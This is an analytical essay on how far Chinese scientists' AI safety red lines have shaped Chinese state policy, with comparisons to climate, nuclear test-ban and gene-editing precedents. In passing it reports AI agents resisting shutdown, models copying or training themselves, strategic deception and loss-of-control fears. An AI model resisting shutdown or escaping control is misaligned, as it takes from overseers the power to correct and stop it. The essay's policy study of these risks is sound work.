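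The sequence partly supports Sheehan. A website commentary on an American accident raised the danger of losing control in July, and *Qiushi* itself warned of it in stronger terms in November. The earlier commentary makes the November warning look less like an isolated opinion. Sheehan's claim is also narrower than it may sound, since an outlet can publish its strongest warning yet without any change in the leadership's policy.

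The reaction in other state media is evidence against a rapid change. On 23 November *The New York Times* published an opinion article predicting that China would come to panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies. *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI*, published in the state newspaper Global Times, compared the prediction to a work of fiction. It described the American debate as one about whether to "arbitrarily slow AI development" and praised China's steady progress. Global Times is combative and often mocks American journalists, so it is a poor guide to the leadership's private discussions. But its editors evidently did not think that *Qiushi* had announced a new line a week earlier.

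The *Qiushi* warning about conflicting goals resembles the one in Zeng's *China Daily* interview that February, but this doesn't show that he was the source, because Western writers have made the same argument for decades. In July, Zhong had used Bostrom's version, in which an AI system told to make as many paper clips as possible turns the whole Earth into paper clips.

Chinese developers were meanwhile discussing self-improvement as a goal. According to jacquesthibs, Tencent's chief AI scientist called it "a very plain idea", and Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed the Beijing consensus. His company could approve such a model, but the red line also requires human assistance, and it is hard to see how much would remain if a model trains itself. Neither the Framework nor the *Qiushi* article requires Zhipu to work that out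 before it starts.

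## What the state has done when restraint had a cost

Chinese officials have agreed with the signatories mostly when doing so required little sacrifice. They supported CnAISDA, and CAC's guidance includes a warning that AI might one day copy itself, but neither step required Chinese developers to give anything up. The government also had its own reasons for both steps, so it might have taken them even if no scientist had signed anything.

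We can detect the scientists' influence on state decisions only where they asked for something the state didn't already want. Suppose that soon after the Beijing meeting of March 2024, CAC had ordered companies to report their largest training runs. The order would have burdened an industry that the leadership is eager to promote. If no ministry had been pressing for it, the scientists' advice would be the most likely explanation. Inaction is harder to interpret, because officials may have found the advice too burdensome or may never have considered it.

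### Requests and responses

The signatories made four requests that would burden the state or its companies: registration of powerful models, a fixed share of research spending for safety, proof of safety before release and, from Yao and a few others, a prohibition on superintelligence. For comparison, the table adds a less demanding request from the London statement.

| Request | Source | State's response by December 2026 | Cost of agreeing |
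|---|---|---|---|
| Register models and training runs above a threshold | Ditchley, Beijing | Developers register public AI services, and officials mainly check content. No known rule covers training runs. | Companies would disclose unreleased models |
| Spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety | Ditchley, Beijing | No known fixed share | Less money for building stronger models |
| Prove safety before release | Ditchley, Beijing | Tests before launch, mostly of content. A report linked to CAC recommends wider evaluations. | Regulators could hold back a model that nobody had shown to be dangerous |
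| Prohibit superintelligence | Superintelligence Statement | No prohibition. The foreign ministry criticised an American call for a slower pace. | China might give up a chance to overtake the United States |
| Share information about AI threats across borders | London | Agreement with the United States to set up an incident channel | Some secrecy about accidents |

The state has gone furthest on the last request, an incident channel, which requires the least sacrifice. The American government also wanted one. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, focused on it in his meetings with Chinese officials before a summit in September 2026, according to the Greek technology outlet InfoCom. The signatories may have made the idea more familiar in Beijing, but the two governments could easily have reached this agreement without them.

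China's existing registration system has little in common with the first request in the Beijing consensus, which would require a company to register when it started a large enough training run. China instead requires registration for most new public-facing models, which must also pass a series of tests before release, according to Chan's *China is scared of AI* (2026). A developer could therefore train a model able to copy itself and use it only inside the company without telling anyone. The system would still be a useful base for stricter rules, since officials could add a test for self-copying to the procedure companies already follow.

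### What the binding rules target

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues that China's rules mostly address political and social risks. Officials don't want AI to produce deepfakes of political leaders or give forbidden answers about Taiwan. They also worry about children's safety and users who become dependent on chatbots. The state has therefore issued extensive rules on labelling AI-generated content and limited how humanlike chatbots can be.

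These rules can be expensive for companies. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the American think tank New America, visited China in the summer of 2026. She reported in the *Financial Times* that many companies were worried about complying with a new companion-chatbot regulation meant to prevent self-harm and suicide. Some had removed their AI agents from app stores. She thinks some Chinese rules go further than Western ones.

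So the state can restrain its AI companies when it sees a reason to. According to Sacks, the reason is often an incident inside China, because the Party has to show some response to public demands to keep its authority. When the search company Baidu launched a fleet of driverless taxis in Wuhan, taxi drivers protested that they would lose their livelihoods, and the leadership took notice. Chinese courts have also ruled in favour of people who sued after losing their jobs to AI. No comparable group of harmed people supports the scientists who warn of losing control of AI, and the best-known accidents with AI agents have involved American models.

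Official action on AI agents has been milder. The May 2026 guidelines give developers only general instructions about improper behaviour by their agents. Chan recounts that officials also warned people who had downloaded OpenClaw, a popular tool that carries out tasks on a user's computer, about data leaks and security flaws. Neither measure forbids agents to copy themselves or requires developers to prove that their agents can't.

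CAC has recently shown more interest in testing for the most serious risks. In September 2026, a report linked to the agency covered dangers ranging from attacks on power grids and hospitals to catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence. The report recommended evaluating systems before deployment and monitoring them afterwards. Sacks writes that a reader could mistake it for an American or European safety memo. She describes it as a companion to a new safety framework, apparently version 3.0 of the Safety Governance Framework, which responds to recent incidents such as agents resisting shutdown.

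The signatories have asked for something close to this since 2023, and such a recommendation could be an early version of a binding rule. But a developer can still release a model without following the recommendation.

A duty to prove safety would most obviously belong in a general AI law, but China postponed the one it had planned in 2023, and no such law is known to have passed since. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court ruled that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for injuries and property damage, according to Sacks. Academics with government ties have proposed going further by making AI providers prove that they were not responsible for harm.

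Like the Beijing consensus, the academics' proposal would put the burden of proof on developers, but only after someone had been harmed. Someone hurt by a self-driving car could sue, and the company would have to defend itself. Under the Beijing consensus, the company would have to convince a regulator before anyone got into the car. Liability works tolerably well for accidents of that size because a court can order compensation and other companies will take more care. It would do little about a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, since no company could pay for the damage.

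### Seventeen companies and their promises

Chinese developers have voluntarily accepted some of the scientists' ideas. In December 2024, 17 companies signed safety commitments written by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which MIIT guides. AI Frontiers found that these commitments closely resemble the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers from several countries made at a summit in Seoul that May. The Seoul text is therefore a more likely model for the Chinese commitments than the Beijing consensus, though the scientists may have made companies more willing to sign.

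The companies renewed their commitments in July 2025 under CnAISDA, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek signed the first version but not the second. It gave no publicly known reason and may have had other priorities. It lost nothing obvious by staying away, which suggests that officials were not insisting on participation.

According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that joined the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by the second half of 2025. Companies elsewhere also had a patchy record. These failures weaken the argument that voluntary promises can substitute for rules, because a company that expects its competitors to ignore a promise has a good commercial reason to ignore it too.

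The risk framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 is more useful to a regulator because it includes red lines and warning levels that testers can apply. Before then, Chinese researchers had done little work on strategic deception or on AI that does research by itself. The laboratory ran its evaluations with Inspect, software from Britain's AI safety institute, so British testers could repeat much of the work. AI Frontiers considers the framework a significant step forward but finds Chinese evaluations far less mature than those in the United States and Britain.

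This framework could plausibly lead to a binding standard. Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai laboratory, also chairs the AI safety working group of TC260, the standards committee associated with CAC. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, calls the group arguably the most consequential AI safety body in the country. Zhou could propose one of his laboratory's thresholds as a national standard, and CAC could then make it compulsory. If that happened, the signatories would deserve some credit for the idea, but the position of Zhou, who is not a signatory, would explain much of the result.

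### Who pays for safety research

A fixed share of spending is the easiest of the requests to write into a plan, but no Chinese ministry is known to have adopted one. A quota would also need a definition of safety research. Because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", a developer could count spending on employees who check its chatbot for forbidden political content, and might reach a third of its budget without studying loss of control.

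AI safety work in China gets very little money from outside the state. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety, while independent work in China has "basically no money". One or two of the 539 Chinese billionaires counted by Forbes could fund a sizeable field if they took an interest.

Two laws passed in 2016 make this harder. Under the Charity Law, charities must register, disclose their finances and work under the Party's leadership, which steers donors toward causes that officials already approve of. In 2023 health received 37 percent of Chinese donations and education 25 percent. Under the Overseas NGO Law, a foreign non-profit must register an office or find an approved Chinese partner, and the public-security authorities oversee its work in China. Many Chinese non-profits had received 80 to 90 percent of their money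 from abroad, but in the years after the law took effect they came to get the same share from Chinese donors.

The legislators who passed these laws had other concerns, such as corrupt charities and foreign human rights groups, so the shortage is not evidence that the state considered the scientists' request and refused it. But the shortage means the state would have to provide most of the money itself, and so far it has funded institutions whose main work is not safety. The Beijing Academy of AI trains its own models, and safety is one function among many at the MIIT think tank that tests models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a dedicated safety programme and accounts for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese frontier-safety research, though it also builds large models.

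ChinaTalk considers this shortage a bigger obstacle than ideology. A Chinese graduate who worries about AI can compete for one of a few posts or pursue the subject as a hobby. In America, a young researcher can spend years at a small non-profit on a question that no official yet considers important. Such researchers in China would help the signatories, because officials who doubt that a Chinese model could deceive its testers would find a demonstration by Chinese researchers harder to dismiss than a warning from a famous professor.

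### Zhipu and the first red line

The gap between what scientists signed and what companies are allowed to do is widest on self-improvement. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", although its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing consensus.

Whether Zhipu would cross the first red line depends on what it means by the phrase. If a model wrote its own practice problems, graded its answers and learned from the results while engineers still started the process, watched it and decided when to stop, there would still be some human assistance. If the model also redesigned its training method and chose its own goals, the engineers would do little more than approve the result, and the red line requires more than approval. A regulator could find out by asking Zhipu which decisions people still made, but no known Chinese rule requires this.

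Zhipu is not unusual. Chan reports that Chinese companies, like American ones, are working on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The Chinese companies have less computing power and expect humans to lose control of the process only in the distant future, if at all. Chinese policymakers seem to share that view. They would then see a restriction as slowing China now, in a race it is already losing, to prevent a danger they don't expect soon.

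### The September 2026 dispute

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Amodei wrote that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation, so Chinese officials had to say something about restraint when it might be against their interests.

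State media and the foreign ministry were hostile. On 13 September the *Global Times* described the essay as "packed with containment provisions targeting China". The next day Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, said fearmongering would disrupt the global governance of AI. *China Daily* also rejected the proposed slowdown in an editorial.

These replies are weaker evidence against restraint than they appear, because Amodei had asked both for a slower pace and for the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He thought the whole world would be in serious danger if China took the lead. Even a government that favoured a mutual slowdown would have objected to a plan designed to keep it behind.

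A few days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, said that many AI companies use the method, and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly.

Guo could still have welcomed a slower pace while rejecting the chip controls. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that he did, or that any Chinese official made a counter-offer. But the American government had made no offer for him to answer. On the day he spoke, President Trump called the efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

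No signatory is known to have taken a side in public. Several had reason to agree with Amodei about the pace. Zeng Yi had already argued for slowing down, and Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. But they could have agreed with him on that and still resented the chip controls, and supporting him that week would have meant siding with an American executive against their own foreign ministry. If they did stay silent, that is poor evidence of what they think, but it left the state's position without any prominent Chinese critic.

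### An incident channel and a meeting in Shenzhen

The two governments still held talks during the dispute. He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, and Bessent led the first AI dialogue in the United States that September, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. The dialogue took place alongside trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive.

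Later that month Trump received Xi at the White House. They agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. The Trump administration uses that term for AI in general, so the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue is not a negotiation about the kind of system that Yao wants prohibited.

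On 28 September Guo, speaking for the Chinese foreign ministry, called the result an intergovernmental dialogue on AI and said China was willing to continue it, Xinhua reported. He also wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. The American administration opposes what it calls globalist regulation, so the two sides had agreed to hold talks but not on what the talks should lead to.

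Neither government has explained how the channel will work. The White House gave no starting date, and it is unclear which incidents would count or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

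Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to require its own major AI companies to report serious incidents. This requirement could matter more than the channel itself, because Chinese developers would have a new duty to tell officials when a model escaped its limits, a duty the Venice signatories had wanted in 2024. It would be the clearest sign so far that China was prepared to burden its companies to guard against loss of control, though American diplomacy would explain it at least as well as the scientists' advice.

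Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be near the limit of what US-China relations would allow. In his view, China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation harder.

Both sides sent mixed messages before the next summit. On 10 November Bessent said he expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Three days later Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, asked for more dialogue on AI and criticised treating everything as a security question (VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026)). On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers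 rent in foreign data centres. The same day, China News Service reported, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive" circles when a journalist asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent gave the American account on television the next day, saying both leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions involving AI and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. He added that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

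The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The quoted passage doesn't mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. The two accounts are compatible, but only the American one contains a commitment that anyone could later accuse China of breaking.

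The military agreement would extend one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Both agreements restrict what armed forces may do with AI, whereas the five red lines restrict AI systems themselves, and none covers military command. China could keep both promises while training any model it liked. Military leaders have their own reasons not to let software start a war, so the signatories' advice is not needed to explain either promise.

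The two governments set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. If they exchange testing methods as Bessent expected, Chinese officials will need people who understand such tests. Several signatories and their colleagues do, so they would gain more access to officials, whatever those officials decided.

### Do Beijing's worries lie elsewhere?

Chan and MIRI draw different lessons from much the same record. Chan argues that Western safety experts too often assume that China shares their fears. He thinks Chinese policymakers care most about political stability, resilient supply chains and adopting AI across the economy, and he sees no reason for them to accept a slowdown when they don't think a crisis is close. CNA likewise found that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable.

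MIRI argues that China wants to coordinate on AI risk, and its evidence is what Chinese officials have said to foreigners. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, warned at Davos that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". China's Global AI Governance Initiative supports discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI.

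The officials' statements are decent evidence that China would take part in talks, but much weaker evidence that it would accept limits, because none of the officials named a model, a threshold or an activity that China would give up. Zhang Jun spoke three months before the first IDAIS meeting, so the IDAIS joint statements can't have prompted him. Zeng briefed the Security Council in the same month as Zhang, and the two men may have influenced each other or simply agreed.

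Chan's reading fits the binding rules better, but he overstates it when he writes that the founders of Chinese AI companies don't warn about superhuman AI the way Altman once did. Zhang Peng's signature on the call to prohibit superintelligence comes close to such a warning. Chan's article also appeared in September, two months before *Qiushi* carried its warning about a threat to human survival.

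Chan saw limited signs of change. A senior CAC official had warned of "extreme loss of control" and cited the American accidents. An American security company had also used AI to build an experimental tool that could quickly take over accounts on WeChat, which has 1.4 billion monthly users. Chan thinks shared fears of cyberattacks and runaway systems could lead the two countries to cooperate out of national interest. This view is also hopeful, but the cooperation he describes would come from Chinese officials responding to threats against China, with the signatories playing no part.

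If the United States offered a mutual limit on training frontier models without tighter chip controls, MIRI would expect China to negotiate seriously, while Chan would expect it to see little benefit. No American government has made that offer, and Trump has ruled out anything that might "stifle" the technology. China's willingness to join a halt is therefore untested, even after the angry replies of September.

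China could meet the scientists' domestic requests without American agreement. In March 2024 the signatories asked it to register its largest training runs "immediately," and it already has an agency that collects filings from developers. Registration would burden the companies somewhat, but probably less than withdrawing their products to satisfy the chatbot rules, as some of them did. More than two and a half years after the request, no such register is known to exist, which supports Chan on this point.

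## Earlier cases in which experts changed Chinese policy

China has accepted limits on other technologies after its experts argued for them. The best-known cases are climate change, nuclear testing, gene editing, and the first rules on algorithms and deepfakes. In each case the state had its own reasons to act, and experts influenced the timing and content of the policy more than the decision to adopt one.

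### Climate change

Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that people who want China to take AI risks seriously should study how it came to take climate change seriously. He uses "climate-pilled" to mean that Chinese policymakers sincerely believe that climate change is real and serious, and that China should do something about it.

In 1988, China became a founding member of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. But it resisted binding emissions limits for years because its factories were growing faster than its power grid. Peak demand for electricity often exceeded supply by 10 to 20 percent, and blackouts were common. Chinese negotiators argued that rich countries had caused most past emissions and should bear more of the cost. Some commentators spoke of a "low-carbon conspiracy", a Western plot to slow China's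 development.

Chan attributes much of the change to a study that twelve government agencies carried out over four years. The study, published in 2006 as the *National Assessment Report on Climate Change*, found that warming was already damaging China's ecosystems and threatening its food supply, partly through worse droughts. Officials could then see climate policy as a way to protect Chinese farms, regardless of what other countries wanted.

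Chan dates the turning point to the mid-2000s in one passage and the late 2000s in another. The later date fits the government's decisions better. In 2007 President Hu Jintao still said that developed countries should cut emissions first and that developing countries had to prioritize their economies. The government made its first numerical pledge in November 2009, promising to cut carbon emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 percent from the 2005 level by 2020. Total emissions could still rise under this target if the economy grew fast enough.

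Scientists had been asking for a role in policy before the assessment came out. In June 2005, Ye Duzheng and Qin Dahe, who then headed the China Meteorological Administration, wrote to the Party's Central Committee with other senior scientists to propose a national expert committee on climate change. The government established it in early 2007, according to *Shaping China’s Climate Change Epistemic Community*. Most of its members were meteorologists and atmospheric physicists. This success gave the scientists access, but the decision on emissions came nearly three years later.

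Scholars of the period generally think the experts mattered. FNI's *The Power of Advice* (2010) argues that earlier research on China had underestimated them. *China's Participation in Global Governance on Climate Mitigation* credits Chinese experts with helping to move the government from refusing any numerical target to accepting one tied to economic output. A more cautious doctoral thesis, *Experts and the science-policy interface in China’s climate policy* (2022), describes experts as supplying "ammunition" for China's negotiators, while policymakers at home wanted help with targets and plans. On that account, many experts served a policy that others had chosen. State support also helped create the expertise. Chinese scientists published relatively little on climate in English before 2010, and much more once the leadership had committed itself.

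Economic interest also explains a good deal. China imports much of its oil and gas, so solar panels and electric cars make it less dependent on foreign suppliers. Chan replies that energy security can't be the whole explanation, because China has plenty of coal and is still trying to move away from it. That is a fair point, but coal smoke pollutes Chinese cities, which gave officials another domestic reason to move away from coal.

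Talk of a conspiracy faded after 2011, when clean technology became a core part of the five-year plan, though Chan leaves open whether censors also helped suppress such talk. By 2025 China's clean-technology exports exceeded $220 billion, according to Mother Jones' *John Kerry* (2026). In March 2026, two decades after the assessment, a five-year plan promised for the first time that China would help lead global climate governance.

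### The nuclear test ban

China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, on 24 September 1996. It was the second country to sign, and the treaty had still not entered into force by March 2026, according to CAPSS (2026). Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China’s Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, write that this was the first time China had agreed in a multilateral treaty to cap its own weapons capabilities under verifiable conditions. This is the most encouraging precedent for supporters of an AI treaty, because China accepted the cap while its arsenal was technically far behind the American one.

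The scientists' part in it began with a dialogue much like IDAIS. After the 1949 revolution, China cut most of its scientific ties with the West, and its nuclear scientists dealt mainly with Soviet and Eastern Bloc colleagues (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang, 2019) describes how American physicists restored contact. In May 1988 Wolfgang Panofsky, who was advising China on a particle collider, held an arms control seminar in Beijing. Several of the Chinese participants worked on nuclear weapons.

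Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of China's weapons programme, stayed away from the seminar. T. D. Lee, a Chinese American Nobel laureate, arranged for Panofsky to have lunch with Zhu the next day. Zhu then got permission from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, to hold formal talks. During the talks, which opened in October, the Chinese scientists reported to him every night, and he suggested questions to ask and opinions to express. In 1991 he became chairman of a new Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control, whose members were all government employees.

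At a meeting in California that year, Zhu, who had spent his career building nuclear weapons, said that people had exaggerated their military significance. No signatory of the AI red lines has comparable authority over Chinese AI.

The American participants thought the talks had worked. Panofsky believed that they probably helped persuade China to give up its claim to "peaceful" nuclear explosions for civilian purposes. Richard Garwin, another physicist in the American group, counted China's signature of the test ban among their achievements. Both men had an interest in seeing their own project as a success. He Zuoxiu, a Chinese participant, changed his mind about peaceful explosions, but said he did so because of the nuclear pollution, not because of anything Panofsky told him. Wang considers the overall effect hard to measure because the talks were confidential and the Chinese archives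 are largely closed.

The same weapons scientists also used their knowledge of arms control to get more tests. In 1986 Zhu and his colleagues convinced the government to speed up testing because they expected the United States to propose a ban, and they did so again in 1992. China carried out six tests in the 25 months to July 1996, more than twice its usual rate. The faster testing is the clearest evidence of the scientists' influence, and it helped China finish work on new warheads before the limit on testing applied.

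As the negotiations went on, people in the military and the weapons laboratories argued that China was "not technically ready" to sign. The foreign ministry replied that China's standing as a responsible great power was at stake, and that a treaty would bring the peaceful conditions its economy needed. According to Gill and Medeiros, the leadership sided with the ministry. That decision may have been easier because China's modernisation was further along than foreigners assumed.

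Foreign pressure strengthened the ministry's case. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Japan had suspended its grants to China over the tests, and people protested at Chinese embassies in Central Asia. China could still stop without appearing to give in to the United States, and when it announced its moratorium, it said it was responding to the many states without nuclear weapons. *China and the CTBT Negotiations* adds that the treaty suited China's long-standing official support for abolishing nuclear weapons.

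Zou Yunhua, a military officer and Zhu's assistant on arms control, attended the 1988 talks. In January 1994, as the treaty negotiations began, Zou wrote in a Chinese journal that a test ban was "an inevitable development". The talks may have mattered less for persuading Zhu than for training people like Zou, who understood the treaty and worked inside the institution most opposed to it.

### Gene editing after He Jiankui

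In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of human embryos to make them resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born as a result. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment in an open letter almost at once. Official guidelines from 2003 already ruled out pregnancies from edited embryos but carried no criminal penalty, so a Shenzhen court convicted He of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019.

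In December 2020, China's legislature made it a crime to implant a gene-edited human embryo. The law took effect in March 2021 and sets a maximum sentence of seven years in the worst cases.

Of the four cases, this law is the closest to a red line because it forbids an act outright. It is narrower than most of the Beijing consensus, since Chinese laboratories may still edit embryos for research. Much like the behavioural red lines of the Shanghai statement, the law restricts how scientists use an ability but lets them develop it.

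The experiment had embarrassed China internationally, and the authorities opened an investigation immediately, so the scientists' letter probably didn't prompt the state to act. Scientists and ethicists had more to contribute to the content of the new rules. Obeying those rules also required little sacrifice, because no Chinese industry depended on gene-edited babies.

The scandal indirectly affected AI policy. In July 2019 the Party leadership approved a national commission on science and technology ethics, whose AI committee includes Zeng Yi. In March 2022 the Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on science and technology ethics, which the science ministry had drafted. Sheehan notes that the opinions list AI, the life sciences and medicine as areas of particular concern. Chinese leaders therefore already group AI with fields in which they have criminalized some research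 practices.

### Recommendation algorithms and deepfakes

In the two cases that concern AI itself, the state had decided what it wanted before experts became involved. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China combined ambitious goals for AI with minimal regulation between 2017 and early 2020, except where something threatened the Party's control of information. In 2017 the Party began a campaign against ByteDance's news apps, which used algorithms instead of editors to select what people read. The term "algorithmic recommendation" first appeared in state media during that campaign.

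CAC then took the problem to the Party's top leaders. In December 2020 the Central Committee called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, in a plan that also covered many other legal and social issues. CAC published a draft regulation on algorithms in August 2021 and the final version that December. It published the deepfake rules in November 2022, five days before the release of ChatGPT.

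Outsiders could add a good deal within this plan. The sociologists' work on food delivery had led to protections for workers, and Tencent had supplied the term "deep synthesis". The algorithm regulation also came to cover unfair pricing and apps designed to be addictive, and it gave users the right to switch recommendations off. Sheehan names Xue Lan and Liang Zheng of Tsinghua, who both later signed the Global Call, among the notable scholars in Chinese debates on AI governance. He does not say that either wrote these provisions, but they belong to the circle that such ideas came from.

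The rules burdened companies, some of which had to make more than five separate filings for a single app, one for each algorithm. In early meetings, CAC officials reportedly understood so little of the technology that company staff explained it with metaphors.

No foreign government had asked for any of this. Chinese analysts had hoped to learn from the European Union's AI Act, but it was taking too long, so they had to go ahead without it.

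### Four conditions for expert influence

The table compares the cases on four conditions that could help experts change policy. Each time runs from an early intervention by experts to a national decision, except for gene editing, where it starts with He's announcement.

| Case | Visible harm in China | Fit with economic goals | Experts inside the responsible body | Foreign demand China could meet without losing standing | Time to decision |
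|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Yes, after the 2006 assessment | Poor at first, later strong | Yes | Only once China set its own target | 4 years (2005 letter to 2009 target) |
| Test ban | Hardly any | Fairly good | Yes, but many opposed the treaty | Yes | 8 years (1988 talks to 1996 signature) |
| Gene editing | Yes | Almost no cost | As advisers | Yes | 2 years |
| Recommendation algorithms | Yes | Some cost to companies | As advisers and drafters | No foreign demand | 15 months (2020 article to 2021 rules) |
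| Frontier AI | Not yet | Poor for limits on training | As advisers, mostly outside CAC | Not in the current American form | No decision after 3 years |

The table covers only four cases, all of which ended in a decision, so it can't show that any condition is necessary. It leaves out failed campaigns by Chinese experts, which are harder to find. Still, decisions came fastest where people in China had visibly suffered and the remedy was cheap.

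Frontier AI does not yet meet the first condition. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Sheehan asks what will happen when the Party sees AI-enabled cyberattacks as a threat equal to forbidden content. He thinks China has the machinery to respond smoothly. The state has already delayed advanced models for the sake of information control. In 2023 companies held back new models for three to six months while regulators worked out the rules for generative AI and the first approvals, which amounted to licences.

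An occasion for officials to act on the signatories' requests may come soon. A co-founder of Zhipu predicted that China would have a model equal to Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, and an American think tank put the date at February 2027. A cyberattack that shut down Chinese hospitals would do more to advance the requests than another statement would, but officials might respond only by improving cyber defences.

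In its relation to economic goals, AI safety policy resembles climate policy before 2009. AI safety entered the five-year plan for the first time in March 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), but the same plan gave AI development a much higher priority than the previous plan had. Testing and monitoring are compatible with that priority, but a limit on training is not, unless officials come to believe that an accident would set the industry back more than the limit would.

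The 2009 carbon target could be a model for a compromise, since it restrained emissions relative to economic growth instead of capping them. Zhou Bowen similarly proposes that safety should advance at the same rate as capability, which Chinese officials would probably accept more easily than a ceiling on capability. Compliance would be much harder to check, because there is no unit for safety comparable to a tonne of carbon.

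The signatories partly meet the third condition. Xue and Zeng advise the science ministry, but CAC writes most of the rules. The World Internet Conference, which has close ties to CAC, discussed frontier risks, but the official summaries of its main sessions did not mention AI safety. AI Safety in China concluded that experts, not top political leaders, were still driving the subject there. The climate scientists were better placed because the head of a government agency co-wrote their letter.

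The fourth condition has become harder to meet. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Dario Amodei wants American companies to slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. The test ban also favoured the country with the most test data, but it applied the same rule to every country.

Suspicion of American motives has also spread to people who build AI models. In September 2026 a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI with everyone, and readers overwhelmingly supported him. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* finds that Chinese AI researchers are starting to see nothing but anti-Chinese ideology behind American talk of safety. The "low-carbon conspiracy" was a similar idea that faded when clean technology became profitable, but AI safety has so far offered no comparable reward.

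Chan therefore advises that AI safety has to become a domestic priority in China rather than remain a foreign demand. Western organisations convened the dialogues and published most of the statements, which raises the awkward question of whether the appeals are themselves a foreign demand. No one could dismiss the climate assessment as foreign, because it was a Chinese government study of harm to China. The report linked to CAC in September 2026 is the nearest equivalent for AI, but no study of frontier AI by a dozen agencies is known to exist.

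### Where the comparison fails

Climate scientists could show officials droughts and temperature records. Scientists who warn about losing control of AI are describing something that has not happened on a large scale, and a government that waits for evidence as good as the climate record may get it too late. The speed of AI development also matters, because if the signatories took as long as the nuclear scientists did, counting from the first IDAIS meeting, China would not agree to a limit until 2031.

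The AI scientists' lack of success so far is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that they won't influence policy. In 1991, after three years of dialogue, the nuclear scientists had achieved only a new committee, a result comparable to CnAISDA, and China was about to speed up its nuclear testing. An observer could reasonably have concluded then that the talks had changed nothing, but China's policy did later change, though not necessarily because of the scientists.

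The test ban is also a poor guide to AI because a country that wants only to deter attack can decide that it has enough warheads of a good enough design. China's leaders seem to have been close to that point by 1996. AI has no obvious stopping point, because companies and armies can benefit from a better model however capable their current one is. Clean energy had a different advantage, because solar panels produce the same electricity as coal plants, whereas a government that gave up superintelligence would have no substitute for it.
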